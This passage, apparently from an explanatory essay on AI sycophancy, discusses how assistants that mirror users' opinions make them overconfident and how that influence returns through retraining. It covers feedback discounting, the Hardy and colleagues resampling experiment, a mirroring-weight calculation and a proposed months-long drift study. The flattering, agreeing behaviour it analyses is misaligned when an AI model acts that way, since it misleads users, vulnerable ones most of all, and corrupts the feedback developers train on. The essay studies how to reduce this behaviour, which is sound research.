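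Developers could discount feedback that the assistant has shaped, because reducing agreement in each conversation does not prevent the assistant's influence from returning through training. In Qiu and colleagues' model, with 100 users and trust of 0.105 in each direction, the influence was 1.10 times as large each time it returned. If the developer ignored a tenth of the confidence that users had gained from the assistant, the influence would be 0.99 times as large each time and would gradually disappear.

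To do this, the developer has to know how much of a user's confidence came from the assistant. It could ask some users for their views before showing them an answer, or compare users with similar people who had not discussed the subject with the assistant. Both methods would cost money and yield less data than a thumbs-up button.

A simpler measure is to keep data from before or outside the loop. In the earlier example of repeated retraining, this stopped flattering answers from taking over completely. But old data go out of date and preserve the biases of the people who produced them. New measurements of the world, such as actual film lengths, avoid the problem of outdated data. Giving each version more examples than the last, as in Chazelle and Wang's chains, would help preserve the original message but would not correct it.

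Developers could also change which opinions they pass on. *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* (Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people. Participants saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. They earned a bonus for correct answers and another for every dot of one colour, which biased them towards seeing that colour. Some also saw how a previous group had judged the same dots, so the bias could build up from group to group.

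The researchers' remedy gives each earlier judgement $x$ by person $j$ a weight of

$$w \propto \frac{p(x)}{q_j(x)},$$

where $q_j(x)$ is the probability that this person would make the judgement, given her bias, and $p(x)$ is its probability in the wider population. They then draw a new sample of judgements using these weights.

Suppose each member of a group would choose green 70% of the time, while the wider population would choose it 50% of the time. Each "green" gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and each "blue" a weight of 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. If six of the eight members chose green, the next group would see about 56% green on average instead of 75%. All the judgements still come from the original group, but the unexpected ones count for more.

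In an experiment with 2,464 people, those who judged alone chose the colour that paid them 54.0% of the time. Seeing the previous group's judgements raised this to 56.7%, and resampling lowered it to 54.5%. Accuracy was 57.4% for people judging alone, 63.0% with ordinary social information and 62.1% with resampling. Resampling removed about four fifths of the added bias while keeping most of the benefit of learning from others. When more biased people were more likely to have their judgements passed on, resampling removed about three quarters of the added bias.

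For an assistant, $x$ could be a rating, and a rare thumbs-down from someone who approves of nearly everything would count for more. Hardy and colleagues did not test this on AI training, where choosing $p$ would be much harder. Their bonus created biases towards blue and green, so they had a clear idea of what a balanced population would look like. For political opinions, the developer would have to decide which mix of views the model should learn from. Resampling also cannot correct a mistake that the whole population shares.

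### Following or leading the user

Most of these measures lower the mirroring weight, but the lowest weight is not always best. An assistant that always follows a user makes her more certain of her own prior, but one that never does pulls everyone towards the assistant's prior.

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows what is at stake. Suppose many users estimate the share of new films that run more than two hours. Their errors are typically 20 points but cancel out on average, while the assistant's prior is wrong by 10 points for everyone. If a share $g$ of the gap between a user and the assistant remains, the average squared error is

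$$g^2 \times 20^2 + (1-g)^2 \times 10^2.$$

The table uses the earlier model of a user who remembers everything. Each user has a prior strength of 20 and hears ten examples in each of 20 sessions. The calculation ignores chance variation in the examples.

| Mirroring weight | Typical error of one user | Error of the average user | Spread of opinion (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3 points | 9.1 points | 1.8 points |
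| 0.3 | 8.9 points | 8.0 points | 3.9 points |
| 0.8 | 13.3 points | 3.6 points | 12.8 points |
| 1 | 20 points | 0 points | 20 points |

Individual users are about equally accurate at weights of 0 and 0.3, but a weight of 0.3 preserves twice as much disagreement among them. Disagreement is useful because people who compare their estimates can discover a mistake only if they don't all share it. If the assistant's error were only 2 points, following the user would help much less. At every weight, each user ends up believing she has the equivalent of 220 observations, so users who have learned nothing are as certain as the others.

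The case for personalisation is strongest when the user knows more than the assistant, as she does about her symptoms and budget, or when the answer depends on her tastes. Batista and Griffiths note that matching what the user has in mind is often right in creative work. Personalisation also prevents one company's model from pushing millions of people in the same direction.

Independence matters most when someone wants to find out whether she is right, because a second opinion that depends on the first adds little. Agreement can also do more harm to a vulnerable user, who may have nobody else to question a false belief.

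We think assistants should generally follow users' goals and circumstances, but not their guesses about facts. This rule doesn't settle moral and political questions, where people disagree about what would count as a mistake. Jain and colleagues suggest that in political discussions, models should recognise a user's views and also introduce other perspectives when appropriate. That seems better than either extreme, although the model still has some influence through its choice of perspectives.

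### Measuring drift over months

To choose between these measures, a developer would need to follow the same users for several months. It could randomly assign them to versions of an assistant with different mirroring weights, and include a group that used an assistant only for unrelated tasks. One version should be neutral, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether agreement made people surer or disagreement made them less sure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an agreeing AI with a neutral one for this reason, and adds a challenging one in some of its studies.

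Before the experiment, users would state their positions on a range of subjects and how confident they were in them. The developer would record the model's answers when nobody has given it a view. Monthly surveys could then show whether users were moving towards the model's prior, staying where they began or becoming more extreme, and whether their opinions were spreading out or converging. A final survey a month after the experiment would show which changes lasted.

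Some survey questions should have known answers that users can't easily look up. If users become 90% sure of more answers and about 90% of those answers are right, their extra confidence is justified. If only 70% are right, the assistant may have made them too certain.

The experiment would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in average position. Adjusting for initial opinions would reduce this to about 2,300 per group if those opinions had a correlation of 0.8 with the final ones. Detecting a 5% difference in the spread of opinion would take about 3,300 people per group if opinions roughly follow a normal distribution. These numbers are small for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but few outside researchers could recruit so many people for so long.

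Repeated surveys might change people's opinions, so some users should answer only at the start and end. The developer should also avoid making any version more sycophantic than the current assistant, because a few participants may be vulnerable to delusions. It could compare the current assistant with less agreeable versions instead.
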